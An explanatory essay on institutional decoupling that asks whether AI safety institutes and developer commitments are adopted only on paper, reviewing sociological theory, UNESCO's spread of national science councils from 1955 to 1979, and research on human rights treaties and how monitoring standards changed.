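# Do internationally promoted AI safety institutions get adopted on paper but not in practice?

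## Why states copy institutions, and what it means to adopt one only on paper

Decoupling is a lasting gap between what an organisation or a state has formally adopted and what it does or achieves. A government may pass a law and never apply it, or open an agency that has a director and a budget but handles no cases. Sociologists began to theorise about such gaps in the 1970s, often writing about American schools and hospitals, and later applied the idea to states. Many states have similar ministries, plans and commissions despite differences in wealth and history. International organisations and leading states promote these models, and governments adopt them, but adoption does not necessarily change anything in practice. For artificial intelligence, the question is whether governments and companies put into practice the safety institutions that others urge on them, or adopt them only on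 paper.

Many governments have an AI committee, meaning a national council, commission or task force that steers or advises on AI policy. Some also have an AI safety institute, a government-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced AI (a few now use the word "security" or another name). Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have made promises to governments, including some about pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines a model before its release. Like an institution, a promise can exist only on paper, because keeping it takes much more staff and money than signing it. These institutions and promises are recent, so it helps to start with what sociologists and political scientists have learned about older institutions.

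### Structure as a source of legitimacy

The usual explanation of formal organisation, which goes back to Max Weber, is that as markets and states grow, the work gets complicated, and the people in charge need departments, rules and job descriptions to coordinate it. An idle office makes little sense on this explanation. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, pointed out that it assumes organisations follow their formal structures in practice. Much of the research had found that people often broke the rules, decisions went unimplemented, and inspection could be too vague to coordinate anything.

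Meyer and Rowan's alternative explanation was that formal structure also earns legitimacy. Law, professional training and public opinion support shared views about which departments and procedures a proper organisation has. Meyer and Rowan called these views myths, meaning that people accept them without checking results. The views may still be true, and some began as practices that worked. An organisation that adopts the approved departments and procedures looks prudent and modern, which brings it money and trust, while one that lacks them looks negligent. A no-smoking sign protects a building's owner from accusations of negligence even if nobody enforces it, and a firm's econometric forecasts can reassure investors even if nobody reads them.

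Organisations shield their daily work from the approved parts of their structure because those parts come from outside and are general, while the work is particular. A bus company has to serve the required routes with or without passengers, and a curriculum that the government mandates may not suit the pupils in the room. The approved parts also conflict with each other, because they come from different sources. An organisation that enforced all its own rules would therefore do its work badly, and one that inspected itself closely would put the mismatch on public record. It could refuse the rules, but then it would lose support. It could admit that its structure does not fit its work, or promise reform, but either would concede that the present arrangement is no good. The stable solution is to keep the structure and let people do the work without following it closely. Goals stay vague (hospitals,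 as Meyer and Rowan put it, "treat, not cure, patients"), managers delegate to professionals and don't look too closely, and the organisation does not collect figures on performance.

This does not require anyone to lie. Staff who believe in the organisation often put a lot of informal effort into making things work, and Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether loosely coupled organisations do worse overall. They also expected the pattern to vary with how easily outsiders can judge the product. Schools, research units and government bureaus produce things that are harder to appraise than, say, a car, and they depend more on confidence. A body whose task is to prevent rare disasters is presumably an extreme case, because a quiet year looks the same whether its staff did good work or none. Meyer and Rowan illustrated their theory with examples but did not test it in the paper, which ends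 with a list of studies that others might do.

### How the copying happens

Six years later the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three ways organisations become alike, which they called isomorphism. One is coercive pressure from those who control an organisation's funding or the laws it must follow. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, they recalled watching consultants work with WNET, New York's public television station, as it struggled with cuts to its government funding under the Reagan administration. The station had strong reason to conform and avoid upsetting its critics in Washington.

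Mimetic pressure is imitation. In the 1950s, statisticians at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, wanted comparable enrolment figures, so they chose to report them for six years of primary school followed by two secondary stages of three years each. Over the following decades, many countries arranged their schooling in the same stages, generally without examining whether this served the purposes of schooling, according to *World Society and the Nation-State* (Meyer, Boli and colleagues, 1997). Normative pressure, the remaining route, spreads through the professions. Meyer and Rowan noted that personnel departments appeared in all sorts of organisations once psychology had a theory of personnel selection and people certified in it.

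How a state comes to adopt an institution may affect what happens afterwards. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) cites research on the global spread of stock exchanges, which found that decoupling was more likely where countries had adopted an exchange under coercion. Beckert (2010) argued that each of the three pressures can make institutions more different as well as more alike.

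Meyer and his colleagues applied this way of thinking to states. Their approach, world society theory, is a branch of sociological institutionalism, which explains institutions by what people regard as legitimate and proper as well as by what is useful. They ask the reader to imagine that someone discovers an unknown society on an unknown island. Without knowing its history or customs, one could forecast that it would soon have a government with the usual ministries, a seat at the United Nations, a standard census and an economic development policy. More than 130 new states had formed since 1945, and they had consistently presented themselves this way.

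Their best evidence is that women's enrolment in universities rose rapidly everywhere in about the same period. If economic development had driven the rise, it should have happened mainly in rich countries, and if local culture had driven it, in Western countries and not in Islamic ones. This is good evidence of a common cause but weaker evidence of what that cause was, since pressure from donors, for example, could also reach many countries at once.

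The same theory also predicts decoupling, where states formally adopt a policy but don't put it into practice. The islanders would find it much easier to create a ministry of education than to build schools and staff them. States that cannot carry out a policy may plan for it instead, and states that cannot plan may just write the principle into their constitutions. Meyer and colleagues expected the islanders to become cynical, and expected that cynicism to lead mainly to more planning and reform. Development scholars use a harsher term, isomorphic mimicry, for copying the form of a working institution without its function. But adoption also gives domestic groups a principle to hold their government to, so the theory allows that paper commitments can later gain some force.

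This account tends to assume that the promoters of a model believe in it. *Symbolic pressures and the subtle dynamics of the institutional game* argues instead that policymakers often promote a practice while silently expecting only ceremonial adoption, and count on the recipients to understand this. If so, some institutions that exist only on paper are what both sides wanted.

The timing of adoption can help distinguish governments that copy an institution for legitimacy from those that adopt it out of need. Tolbert and Zucker (1983), in *Institutional sources of change in the formal structure of organizations*, followed American cities from 1880 to 1935 as they adopted civil service procedures, which replaced political patronage in hiring with formal rules. Before about 1915, a city's own characteristics predicted whether it adopted the procedures, which suggests that the early adopters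 had problems they wanted the reform to solve. Later, the same characteristics no longer predicted adoption. By then, civil service rules had become something a proper city was expected to have. Where state law required the reform, it spread quickly to every city, with no slow first stage.

Scholars have applied this classic study's two-stage pattern well beyond city governments. But Tolbert and Zucker inferred that late adopters sought legitimacy because other explanations failed, and the pattern could have another cause, such as a problem that all cities came to share. More importantly, they explained which cities adopted and when, but not what those cities did afterward. A city that adopted late, for appearances, may still have run honest examinations.

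### Two ways of falling short

An institution can fail after adoption in two ways, which Bromley and Powell (2012) distinguish in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*. In policy-practice decoupling, the rule or body exists but nobody puts it into effect, as when an inspectorate never inspects. In means-ends decoupling, the rule or body operates as designed but does not produce the intended result, as when an inspectorate visits every site on schedule but prevents no accidents.

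Most earlier research dealt with rules that organisations adopt but don't follow. Bromley and Powell argue that rules that are followed but do little to achieve their goal are now more common and matter more. Demands for accountability and transparency have grown, they say, so organisations find it harder to adopt a policy and then ignore it. Instead they implement it, and then have to monitor and report on activities whose connection to the goal is unclear. Bromley and Powell say this makes internal structures ever more complex, leads to constant reform, and draws money and attention away from the organisation's core work. For example, an organisation may set up an audit committee, hire internal auditors and carry out audits that are only loosely connected to its purpose.

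In *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley and colleagues looked for both kinds in a random sample of 200 nonprofit organisations around San Francisco. They asked each leader about strategic planning, a business practice that funders and board members had been urging charities to adopt. Ninety-three had a plan or were writing their first. The plans differed enormously, and so did how people used them. Some believed in their plan fervently, while others never put it into practice. Counting the organisations with a strategic plan would have missed nearly all of this variation, and counting the countries with a given agency is open to the same objection.

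The two kinds of decoupling need different tests. To test for policy-practice decoupling, researchers can check whether the institution hired people, held meetings, spent its budget and carried out the inspections in its mandate. Documents and interviews can often settle that. These checks miss means-ends decoupling, because the institution does well on every internal measure. To detect it, researchers have to look at the outcome and have some idea of what it would have been without the institution.

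The federal civil service reform of the 1880s shows the difference between following a rule and achieving its purpose. According to a study of the US Customs Service published by the Cato Institute, ten years after the reform nearly 60 percent of employees in the reformed districts had got their jobs through an examination, so the rule was in use. The recruits' occupational backgrounds also suggested that they were better qualified. The researchers treated whether those districts collected customs revenue more cost-effectively as a separate question, which hiring figures could not answer. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling (2024)* calls for the same shift in research on corporate social responsibility, from whether companies carry out their programmes to how the programmes affect society and the environment.

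### The argument that compliance is cheap

Political scientists have a rival account of why states join international agreements, and it comes from a debate about compliance. In the early 1990s a group of scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, reported that states generally complied with these agreements even though hardly anyone enforced them. They concluded that lapses call for help and discussion, not punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was good but rejected this conclusion. They argued that states mostly choose agreements that ask for little more than they would have done anyway.

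Downs and colleagues use the example of a school orchestra. A school board cuts rehearsals by 75 percent, and a board member who goes to the concerts counts no more wrong notes than in a neighbouring district that made no cuts. She decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn, and unless she allows for the difficulty of the music, she can't judge from her count whether rehearsals help. The equivalent of difficulty for treaties is what they call depth, the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

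In a small model of a trade agreement, deeper cuts need stronger enforcement. Two states would each charge a 100 percent tariff without a deal. Both gain from a mutual cut, but each gains more in the short run by cheating while the other complies. As the cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. The threat that the other side will return to high tariffs for a while keeps each state in the deal. With an interest rate of 5 percent per period, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs a threat of two periods of retaliation. Even a threat to retaliate forever supports a cut of only about 37 percent.

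The historical evidence is suggestive but mixed. The SALT II arms treaty allowed the superpowers' nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in emissions of chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that the Montreal Protocol restricts, came before states ratified it (though cuts that firms make because they expect a treaty are hard to distinguish from cuts they would have made anyway). In world trade, commitments did deepen, and enforcement grew with them. The arms agreements of the end of the Cold War are evidence against the argument, since one of them cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues doubt that these agreements were as deep as they look, because the Soviet system whose behaviour would serve as the baseline had ceased to exist. They may well be right, but the argument depends heavily on an estimate of what would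 have happened otherwise, and they admit that their method is crude.

If states copy world models, adoption should spread fast and with little regard to local need, and practice should lag furthest behind where money and trained people are scarce. If states sign commitments that require little of them, most will comply and little will change. Where a commitment requires a lot, Downs and colleagues would expect either enforcement or cheating, including by capable states. They report that Japan, Italy and the United States all had warships heavier than the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s permitted or than they had announced, though all three had the means to weigh their ships. Training and funds may help a government that cannot run its new agency, but will do little for one that does not want to run it.

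The existence of an institution only on paper does not by itself show which account is right. Founding a public body usually demands little of a government, while letting it obstruct something that a ministry or an industry wants demands much more. A government that cares only about its interests might found the body but not let it obstruct anything, and it would then look just like a government that copied a model it could not run.

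### The gap and the effect

Even if most of these bodies do nothing, it does not follow that the bodies as a group made no difference. An invented example with round numbers shows why.

Suppose 100 states each set up an office to inspect large dams every year. Some years later, 30 of the offices inspect dams and 70 inspect none. The gap is the number of states that have an office but no inspections, which is 70. The effect is the number of states that inspect their dams minus the number that would have done so without an office. If 10 would have inspected them anyway, the effect is 30 minus 10, or 20 states. A critic could truthfully call 70% of the offices a sham, even though 20 states have inspections they would otherwise lack.

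If the states instead agree only to keep a list of their dams, and 98 do so but 97 would have kept one anyway, both the gap and the effect almost vanish. Downs and colleagues think this situation is typical of treaties. Under the original promise, engineers in the public works ministries might already have inspected dams in 35 states and stopped in some of them when the new office took over the job. The gap would again be 70, but the office would have done harm.

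| Invented case | Adopters | Practise with the body | Would practise without it | Gap | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding promise, some change | 100 | 30 | 10 | 70 | +20 |
| Easy promise, little change | 100 | 98 | 97 | 2 | +1 |
| Demanding promise, displaced inspectors | 100 | 30 | 35 | 70 | −5 |

The gap also depends on how much the states promised. If the offices had promised to inspect every bridge as well, more adopters might fall short with no change in how inspectors behaved. The effect in the table is on practice only. If the inspectors check paperwork and the dams burst as often as before, the 20 extra states are a case of means-ends decoupling. International lawyers similarly distinguish compliance from effectiveness, the two terms in the title of Raustiala's (2000) *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*.

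Nobody can observe what a state with the institution would have done without it. Researchers estimate this from what adopters did beforehand or from what states without the institution do, and both can mislead. Tolbert and Zucker's result gives some idea of the direction of the error. If early adopters act because they already want the problem solved, many of them would have done something about it anyway, and a comparison with non-adopters will overstate the institution's effect. Late adopters seem to offer a fairer test, since their own circumstances no longer predict who adopts, but a government that sets up a dam safety office because it cares what other governments think may have begun inspecting its dams for the same reason, rather than because of the office.

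## The science councils that UNESCO promoted, 1955 to 1979

A national science council is a public body that plans, coordinates or funds a country's research. Britain set up an early version in 1915, and the United States founded its National Science Foundation in 1950. Over the next two decades UNESCO, which now also advises governments on AI policy, urged its member states to set up councils of their own. *International organizations as teachers of norms* (Finnemore, 1993) reports that 14 countries had a state science policy body before 1955 and 89 had one by 1975. Some of the countries that joined in this period had hardly any scientists, so these councils are a good place to look for institutions that exist only on paper.

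Finnemore first tested the usual explanation, that governments create an agency when they need one. If that were true of science councils, countries should have founded them at similar levels of need. She looked at how much research each country was doing when it founded its council, how rich it was, and how much it spent on its military, since a state that fears its neighbours may want to direct its scientists. None of these measures predicted adoption. Congo founded its council in 1963, when it reported nine scientists in research jobs and spent 0.11 percent of GDP on research. Its GDP per head was $253, and it spent about 2 percent of national product on defence. Cameroon followed in 1965 with eighty scientists and not much more money.

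This result rules out a need to coordinate existing research, since a country with nine scientists has almost nothing to coordinate, but its government may want a council in order to get more scientists. UNESCO argued along these lines. Davis (1983), in *L’UNESCO et la promotion des politiques scientifiques nationales en Afrique sub-saharienne, 1960-1979*, pointed out that industrial states developed science policies because they already did a lot of science, while developing countries were told that a science policy was a precondition for economic growth. The dates are ambiguous too, because dozens of colonies became independent in these years, and a new state sets up many public bodies at once.

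Yong Suk Jang studied timing more directly in *The worldwide founding of ministries of science and technology, 1950–1990* (2000). Jang used event-history analysis to estimate the chance that a country without a ministry would found one in a given year, and how that chance changed with the country's circumstances. Need mattered among the early founders, while conformity mattered later, as Tolbert and Zucker had found in American cities. This fits Finnemore's result, since most of the countries she counted adopted after need had lost its influence. But neither Finnemore nor Jang set out to measure what the new bodies did.

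### How UNESCO spread the model

UNESCO could not order anyone to found a council and had little money to offer, so it worked by persuasion. Its staff first surveyed the research councils that member states already had, published the results in 1953 and held a meeting, where a member of UNESCO's science department gave a paper on research councils and science policy. In 1961 Pierre Auger, who had recently retired as head of that department, published a survey of world research that proposed an international service to advise governments on science policy. UNESCO staff afterwards routinely cited his survey as the basis of their programme.

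UNESCO had its own reasons to expand its science work. Seventeen African states joined in 1960, and soon afterwards some governments wanted to create a separate United Nations agency for science and technology. René Maheu, UNESCO's director-general, told its executive board in 1963 that no such agency was necessary because the field belonged to UNESCO, and the science budget went up by half. The American representative on the board objected to the new programme because the OECD, the club of rich industrial countries, already had one. The British representative doubted that survey teams in Asia and Africa would find enough facts to be useful.

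UNESCO then held regional conferences. When it held a seminar for Latin America in 1960, only Argentina, Brazil and Mexico had a science policy body. At a conference for African governments in Lagos in 1964, a senior UNESCO official said that political independence without scientific knowledge was a contradiction. Finnemore found that even where a country drafted its own legislation to found a science policy body, the drafters nearly always cited a UNESCO conference as the reason for acting, and most of them largely followed its recommendations.

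Governments could then ask for a mission. According to the STEPS Centre, a British research centre, UNESCO first sent one expert for a short visit to assess the situation. A larger team later came for a longer stay to establish the agency, train its staff and help start the work. UNESCO sent out twenty planning missions in 1965 and 1966 alone. The advisers often attached a model law to their report. In some reports that Davis read, they specified who should sit on each committee, how many times a year it should meet and what it should discuss.

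The full model had three levels. At the top, a committee of ministers would make decisions, a national council with its own secretariat would plan, and another committee would coordinate the ministries. At the second level, separate research councils would fund work in agriculture, industry and other fields. At the third, universities, institutes and technical services would do the work. UNESCO's officials denied that they had a standard model, and they did trim it for governments that clearly could not build all of it. They also adapted it to local ideology. One African government in the 1970s counted griots (hereditary storytellers and musicians) and healers among its scientific personnel, and at its request the UNESCO adviser ran public debates and seminars.

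UNESCO used almost every step of this method in Lebanon. By May 1961 it had a report on Lebanese science, and the country's director general of education was writing to Paris about a proposal for a coordinating body. Yvan de Hemptinne, who later ran UNESCO's science policy unit, suggested an elaborate three-tier structure, which colleagues and the director-general made him simplify. Maheu took a close interest because he thought the project had "great value as an example". The Lebanese president took part in the negotiations.

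That November, Lebanon's National Scientific Commission wrote its own bill. On 8 February 1962, de Hemptinne's unit produced three documents: his bill, comments on the Lebanese bill, and a merged version of the two. His bill guaranteed the council at least 1 percent of the state budget. Lebanon founded its National Council for Scientific Research later that year, and UNESCO kept sending advisers. The deputy director of Britain's science department spent four weeks on a report for the council in 1964, and others came in 1967 and 1968 to advise on science policy and oceanography.

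The same method stalled in Tanzania. A UNESCO consultant reported in April 1967 that the draft constitution of a national research council had been sitting in the Ministry of Agriculture for about 14 months. He concluded that "there are few people really interested" in it, or that those who were had too little influence. Ethiopia's draft was also stuck, and he explained why in a confidential annex. The delays seem to have been temporary, since Finnemore mentions only Kenya as an exception to the general pattern of adoption. Kenya waited until 1977 because its government thought an existing East African body would do. Still, the delays show that founding a council takes some effort, because someone has to get the bill out of the ministry. In Lebanon, that person could call on the president for help.

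Finnemore herself pointed out a weakness in this history. She worked in UNESCO's archives in Paris, where a researcher is likely to find that UNESCO was the cause, even though the archives hold many documents by national governments. She thought archives in a range of national capitals would have been better, but consulting them was not feasible.

Feld's *Planificar, gestionar, investigar* does something close to this for Argentina, using the board minutes of the country's existing research council. The minutes record that UNESCO offered $4,000 and an expert in 1966 for a study of Argentine science policy, and that it sent the head of Belgium's science policy council to give a talk. An adviser to the Argentine board thought the Belgian system would suit Argentina, and at the end of the 1960s the military government created a new national council with Belgian features.

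But Feld also found that Argentina's research council and its national development council were competing for control of science policy. An Argentine member of a United Nations advisory committee passed on its recommendation that every country should have a science policy body at the highest level of government. He then said that Argentina already had one, the research council, and that the national development council should stay out of the field. The research council's board started talking about planning partly because it feared being absorbed. Feld judged that the United Nations system played some part in spreading the new ideas, though perhaps not a central one. Someone reading only the Paris files might well have given UNESCO more credit.

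### What the councils did

Davis is the best source on what happened after adoption in Africa. He read about 45 mission reports, along with other unpublished UNESCO papers, on a programme that served roughly 28 states and regional organisations in tropical Africa between 1963 and 1979. UNESCO let him read most of the reports only on condition that he not quote them directly.

He wrote that the science policy institutions created in this period often existed only in name. Those that did operate were generally too weak to affect the economy, or even how the rest of the government worked. The exceptions appear to have been bodies with firm support from a local authority, as in Senegal and Nigeria. UNESCO's advisers understood this to some extent, and at least once UNESCO refused to help an African state because its planned body would have ranked too low in the government. But UNESCO could only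 insist on a high formal rank, which did not guarantee a minister's support.

The advisers also recommended that ministries collaborate, although ministries usually competed for the same money. The techniques the advisers offered for programming and budgeting research required statistics that most African governments did not have. By the end of 1979 only Senegal and Ivory Coast had adopted computerised research management, both with United Nations funding.

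UNESCO would have had trouble noticing any of this. Davis found that it judged its assistance only by the organisational changes that followed a mission. A mission counted as a success if the government founded a council, whether or not the council ever did anything. Mission reports contained little criticism of the host government, and hardly anyone studied how the bodies worked in practice. Meyer and Rowan had expected organisations to avoid inspecting themselves too closely, but in this case it was UNESCO that avoided inspecting its clients. Davis suggests the reason was political, since UNESCO could please nearly all its member states by treating science policy as a technical management problem.

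Two critics whom Davis cites disagreed about what was at fault. Akin Mabogunje, a Nigerian geographer, said that the councils almost never gave useful leadership because most African development strategies did not involve solving technical problems at home. Industries that imported their technology had little demand for research that a council might direct towards them. Charles Cooper blamed UNESCO for spreading the belief that a country could fix such problems by rearranging its own institutions. Both explanations imply that even a well-staffed council would have achieved little, which makes the councils partly a case of means-ends decoupling.

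In Latin America, which had more scientists, unstaffed councils were a less common problem. Sarthou (2021), in *Identificando prioridades en política científica y tecnológica en Argentina*, counted 39 visits by UNESCO experts to the region between 1966 and 1986 and studied one closely, from 1980, when UNESCO helped Argentina set research priorities for the western region of Cuyo. Officials listed development objectives in a table and scored, from 0 to 1, how much each contributed to the others. Scientists did the same for disciplines. The two groups then scored how much each discipline contributed to each objective, and simple arithmetic turned the scores into a ranking.

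The participants seem to have followed UNESCO's method. They started with 39 objectives and gave top priority to water, new crops and soil conservation, among others. Sarthou found no sign that the results entered provincial or national policy in the following years. The next national plan to set research priorities came in 1996 and used a different method. UNESCO's own manual required a country to have a national development plan and a large, varied scientific community. The military government had no such plan, and it had been purging the universities.

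Argentina's new council had a similar problem on a larger scale. The government gave it the same formal rank as the councils for security and development. Yet in 1966 the regime had sent police into the science faculty of the University of Buenos Aires, one of the country's main research centres, and it did not repair the damage. Between 1969 and 1982 the council's secretariat had ten heads, none of whom lasted three years, and changed its name and place in the government five times.

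The Argentine scientist Amílcar Herrera distinguished between explicit and implicit science policy. As Chávarro (2022) explains in *Innovación y globalización*, a country's explicit policy is what it formally adopts on international advice, and its implicit policy is how far it actually turns to science to meet its needs. Herrera thought explicit policy could do little without implicit policy. Chávarro concludes that Latin American governments mostly imitated foreign models of science policy, which led to a lot of decoupling, but the essay draws on other people's research and does not measure the gap between formal policy and practice.

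Latin American science grew in the years when the councils spread. Vessuri (1987), in *The social study of science in Latin America*, reported that government spending on science and technology rose sixfold in twenty years, and that the number of researchers went from about 30,000 in the mid-1960s to about 100,000 in the early 1980s. The region remained marginal in world science. It is unclear how much of the growth was due to the councils, because universities were expanding anyway. A comparison is even harder to find for Africa, because most states that made a serious attempt at science policy got help from UNESCO at some point, so there is no obvious group of similar countries that tried without it.

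### What a formal policy was good for

Governments kept requesting missions for sixteen years, even though so many councils did so little. Davis attributes much of this to aid. Donors liked to see a plan because they took it as a sign that a government would use their money coherently, and UNESCO's advisers told governments so. In one report, the advisers wrote that outside funding could increase as long as the government spelled out its objectives in science and how it would reach them.

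Donors also benefited from these policy documents. In the 1960s France still ran most of the research institutes in its former African colonies, so it could be accused of scientific imperialism. Once an African government had stated its own research goals, France could say it was serving them and justify the spending to politicians at home. A donor could even help write the goals. For these purposes a policy was useful as soon as it was published, and neither donors nor governments had much reason to check whether the council met. Davis also cites research on development projects in general, which found that governments ran two management systems side by side, one for donors and one that followed their usual practices.

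The same documents were also useful to African governments. France's former colonies had trouble getting money from international agencies, which said that the governments' procedures for planning research were inadequate and that the agencies could not fund institutes under French control. UNESCO's advisers encouraged these governments to use a national policy to monitor French research and gradually bring it into line with their own priorities. Most of the institutes eventually passed to African states. Davis credits UNESCO with helping to decolonise some kinds of foreign research in Africa. This was a change in practice, though not the economic benefit that the councils were meant to produce.

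He is more tentative about how the councils affected scientists. The councils gave scientists a formal role in making policy, and may have led politicians to consult them more. In Latin America the clearest gain was in basic information about research. UNESCO pressed governments to gather comparable figures on their research. According to Feld, many, including Chile, Peru and Uruguay, carried out their first statistical studies of national science in the late 1960s and early 1970s.

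## Human rights treaties and national human rights commissions

Human rights practices are much better documented than the work of UNESCO's science councils, which hardly anyone measured. Amnesty International and the US State Department have reported on individual countries since the 1970s, and researchers have turned their reports into yearly scores, which they can compare with two kinds of formal commitment. States ratify United Nations treaties, which binds them in international law to respect certain rights. Many have also founded a national human rights commission, a public body that investigates abuses and advises the government.

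Ratifying a human rights treaty requires little of a government at first. Each of the main treaties has a committee of experts that reads governments' reports and comments on them, but the committee cannot punish anyone. Complying can threaten a government's hold on power if it relies on torturing and jailing its opponents. Downs and colleagues argued that states mostly choose treaties that require little of them. Human rights treaties require a lot of repressive governments and have almost no enforcement, so that argument implies such governments should either stay out or join and not comply. They did join, and by 2001 the Convention against Torture had 124 member states and the Convention on the Rights of the Child had 191.

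### Repression after ratification

*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), by the American legal scholar Oona Hathaway, made many people less confident in the treaties. It covered 166 countries over nearly forty years and looked at genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's place in politics. States that had ratified a treaty generally had better records than other states. But once Hathaway controlled for other influences on a country's record, ratification was often associated with worse ratings than expected. Her explanation was that a state also signals its position to other governments by ratifying a treaty. Those governments give the state credit for ratifying, and since nobody checks closely, the credit can take the place of real change.

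Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, tested a similar idea on 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They measured murder, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment on a five-point scale, coded mainly from US State Department reports, that runs from rare abuses to terror affecting the whole population. They estimated how a state's score depended on how many of six core treaties it had ratified and how many international non-governmental organisations (NGOs) its citizens belonged to, which they took as a measure of its links to global civil society. They controlled for the state's score the year before, its wealth, trade, population and level of democracy.

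States that were party to more human rights treaties tended to be more repressive, while those with more NGO links tended to be less so. The coefficient on the number of treaties was −0.069 (standard error 0.02). Because that number is hard to interpret, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also calculated the chance that an otherwise average state would get the middle score, at which political imprisonment is extensive and political murder may be common. In the table below, states with "strong" links have more NGO memberships than three-quarters of the sample.

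| Otherwise average state | No treaties ratified | All six ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracy, no NGO links | 32% | 46% |
| Autocracy, strong NGO links | 24% | 37% |
| Democracy, no NGO links | 21% | 33% |
| Democracy, strong NGO links | 14% | 26% |

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui called this the "paradox of empty promises". Governments ratify to look respectable, and some then become more violent behind that cover, which they describe as radical decoupling. Guatemala had ratified all six treaties by 1992, and violations there reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. But every ratification strengthens the idea that all governments should respect these rights, and activists can use that idea against governments that don't. Chilean activists, for example, worked with Amnesty International to publicise disappearances their government was responsible for. On this view, civil society supplies some of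 the enforcement that the treaties lack.

The two halves of the paradox are not equally well supported. The model estimates the effects of treaties and NGO links separately, so it cannot show that activists get their leverage from the treaties. That claim rests on theory and case studies. NGO links may also be partly a result of milder government, since a dictator who lets citizens join foreign organisations has already loosened control a little. Controlling for the previous year's repression reduces this problem but does not remove it.

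The evidence that treaties cause harm is less robust. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui say they can't tell whether ratification encouraged repression or merely failed to stop governments that were already getting worse. When they added controls for each calendar year, the coefficient on treaties shrank by half, to −0.034, and was no longer distinguishable from zero. That version also left out the previous year's repression, so the two estimates are not strictly comparable. The coefficient on NGO links stayed about the same or grew slightly. Something that changed over time in all countries may therefore have made the treaties look harmful.

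### The worst abusers, and citizens who can sue

A treaty might take many years to have any effect if reform requires new laws, trained police and a change of attitude among officials. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007), in *Justice Lost!*, looked for delayed effects in the countries where reform was most urgent. They used Amnesty's reports on 182 states from 1976 to 2003 and examined two treaties that directly cover these abuses, the Convention against Torture and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Repressive governments were just as likely to ratify as other governments. By 2003, the estimated probability that a state had joined at least one of the treaties was close to 1 for both groups.

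They then ran the same model on only the states that were repressive when they ratified, once for each delay from one to fifteen years. Neither treaty had a detectable effect at any delay. A state with the worst possible score had about a 50 percent chance of any improvement, whether or not it had ratified.

These estimates are close to zero but imprecise. One year after a repressive state ratified the Convention against Torture, for instance, the data are compatible with anything from about 40 percent lower odds of a worse score to 55 percent higher odds than without the treaty. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also acknowledge that the treaties may have kept some governments from becoming even more brutal. Still, they found no sign that time alone would solve the problem, even after fifteen years.

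Beth Simmons, an American political scientist, gave a more hopeful account in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She argued that foreign governments gain little by enforcing another state's promises to its citizens, so the citizens have to do it themselves. A ratified treaty helps them by putting the subject on the national agenda, giving lawyers something to cite in court, and letting protesters demand what the government has already agreed to. But people will only make the effort if they have something to gain and some chance of success. Both are most likely in countries that are neither settled democracies, where people already have most of these rights, nor settled dictatorships, where people who demand them are likely to end up in prison.

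Simmons therefore expected treaties to matter most in countries between these extremes, where people had some experience of democracy but their rights were still insecure. Her statistical results on torture fit this expectation. Governments choose whether to ratify, and she tried to account for this by using factors that affect ratification but should not affect torture directly, such as how hard a country's constitution makes it to approve a treaty.

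A treaty commitment can also have consequences after the government that made it has left power. Augusto Pinochet's military government in Chile ratified the Convention against Torture in 1988, presumably without expecting any consequences. Ten years later, British police arrested him in London at the request of a Spanish judge. Britain's highest court ruled in 1999 that he could face extradition for torture committed after the convention had come to bind Chile, Spain and Britain. Britain eventually sent him home on health grounds, after he had spent more than a year under house arrest.

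The 2007 paper supports part of Simmons's argument. Among all states, the covenant on civil and political rights was associated with less repression where institutions were more democratic or where there were more NGOs. This association largely disappeared among states that were repressive when they ratified, even though a fifth of that sample had democratic institutions. That result counts against Simmons's argument, because people in repressive democracies seem to have both a reason to use a treaty and some chance of success. But her argument depends on whether people have lived under an accountable government and are determined to keep it, and a score for a country's current institutions measures that poorly.

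### Monitors who look harder

All of these studies depend on reports by monitors whose methods changed over time. Suppose police in some country torture 1,000 people in 1985, and monitors hear about 100 of them. Ten years later the police torture 500 people, and the monitors, who now have local contacts, hear about 250. Torture has halved, but the annual report lists two and a half times as many victims. Governments were ratifying more treaties over the same years, so a researcher who trusted the reports might conclude that treaties had made torture more common.

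Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui ran a small test of this possibility in their 2005 paper. They drew 15 states at random and compared what the State Department wrote about torture in each one three years before it ratified the Convention against Torture, in the year it ratified, and three years after. They concluded that ratification did not systematically change the length or detail of the reports.

Their own figures leave more room for doubt than that. The passage on torture was longer after ratification in 11 of the 14 states that had ratified, and the average length rose from about 256 words to about 551. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui point out that reports tend to be longer where abuse is worse, which could explain some of this. But their repression score was the same before and after ratification in eight of the 14 states, and the passage got longer in all eight. The State Department was probably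 writing more about torture whether or not a country had ratified anything, which would explain why the harm from treaties shrank when they controlled for the year.

Political scientist Christopher Fariss developed a correction for changing monitoring standards in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014). He argued that monitors had come to look harder for abuse, look in more places and count more acts as abuse. A beating in a police cell that nobody would have mentioned in 1980 might count as torture in 2005. Amnesty and the State Department do not revise their old reports to match, so the same score can describe quite different conditions in 1980 and 2005.

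Fariss's model uses several measures to estimate a country's true respect for human rights in each year, which nobody observes directly. Some measures are scores based on the annual reports. Others are records of particular events, such as genocides and mass killings by governments, which researchers revise when new evidence comes to light. Fariss assumed that the meaning of the event records stays constant, but he let the level of respect needed for a given score on the annual reports change from year to year. If the event records show fewer atrocities while the scores stay flat, the model implies that the monitors have become stricter.

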